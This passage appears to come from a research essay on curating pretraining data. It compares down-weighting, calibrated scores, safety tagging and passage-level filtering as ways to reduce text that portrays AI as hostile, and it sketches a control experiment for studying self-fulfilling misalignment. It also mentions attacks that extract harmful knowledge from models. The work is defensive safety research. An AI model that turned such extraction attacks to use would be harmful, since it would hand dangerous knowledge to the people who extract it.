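Down-weighting by a fixed amount saves only a fifth of the wrongly flagged text and nearly triples the hostile text that remains. Weights based on the classifier's score would do better, but only if the scores behave like probabilities, which raw scores often don't. EleutherAI's classifier flagged anything above 0.0105, while Anthropic's reported results use a threshold of 0.939. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes a standard correction, which is to fit a second small model that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. After this correction, 8% of a sample of a million lines of web text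 scored below 0.5 for quality, and 25% scored below 0.9.

The main weakness of tagging matters less for hostile AI portrayals than for text about weapons. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained on tagged text about weapons still learns how to make weapons, and that a user might extract that knowledge. With hostile AI portrayals, the worry is about the model's tendencies.

The best evidence for tagging comes from a related method. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every passage of up to about 100 words in a pretraining corpus, and trained the model to keep producing them afterwards. It compared this with filtering in an invented medical world, where harmful text identified which drug would cause a given injury. Removing only the harmful text left the model easy to trick, because it could infer the answers from ordinary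 descriptions of side effects. Removing all mention of bad outcomes made the model much safer but cut its accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. With the verdicts, accuracy was 75%, and one attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 31% after narrow filtering. The researchers had defined exactly what was harmful in that world, so the experiment does not show how well tags work when half of them are wrong.

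Cutting passages wastes the least text, since a mistake removes a paragraph instead of a page. There is some evidence that it also works better with poor labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that token-level classifiers could learn from weak labels, while document-level classifiers could not. It also reports that a poor classifier could still filter effectively if the researchers lowered its threshold, accepting more wrong removals, and used enough computing power in training. Those experiments concerned what models know and can do, but a hostile act may be harder to cut out than a fact because the surrounding pages often explain why the machine did it.

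Other uses of the label can tolerate low precision. A researcher who wants examples for a codebook can have people read the flagged pages, and at 49% precision would find a hostile one in every two instead of one in a thousand. A researcher counting hostile portrayals can correct the total:

share of hostile pages = share flagged × precision / recall

Multiplying the flagged share of pages by the classifier's precision and dividing by its recall gives an estimate of the share that portray AI as hostile. With 0.185% of pages flagged, 48.6% precision and 90% recall, the estimate matches the true share of 0.1%. Recall is the uncertain figure, and a researcher who assumes it is 90% when it is actually 60% will underestimate the share by a third.

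Suppose a team studying self-fulfilling misalignment removed all the flagged pages and the trained model behaved better. The cause could be the removal of the 900 hostile pages or of the 950 other flagged pages, which were mostly news, criticism and research. To help separate the two, the team could train a control model on a corpus that keeps the hostile pages but drops 950 others with the same mix of news, criticism and research.
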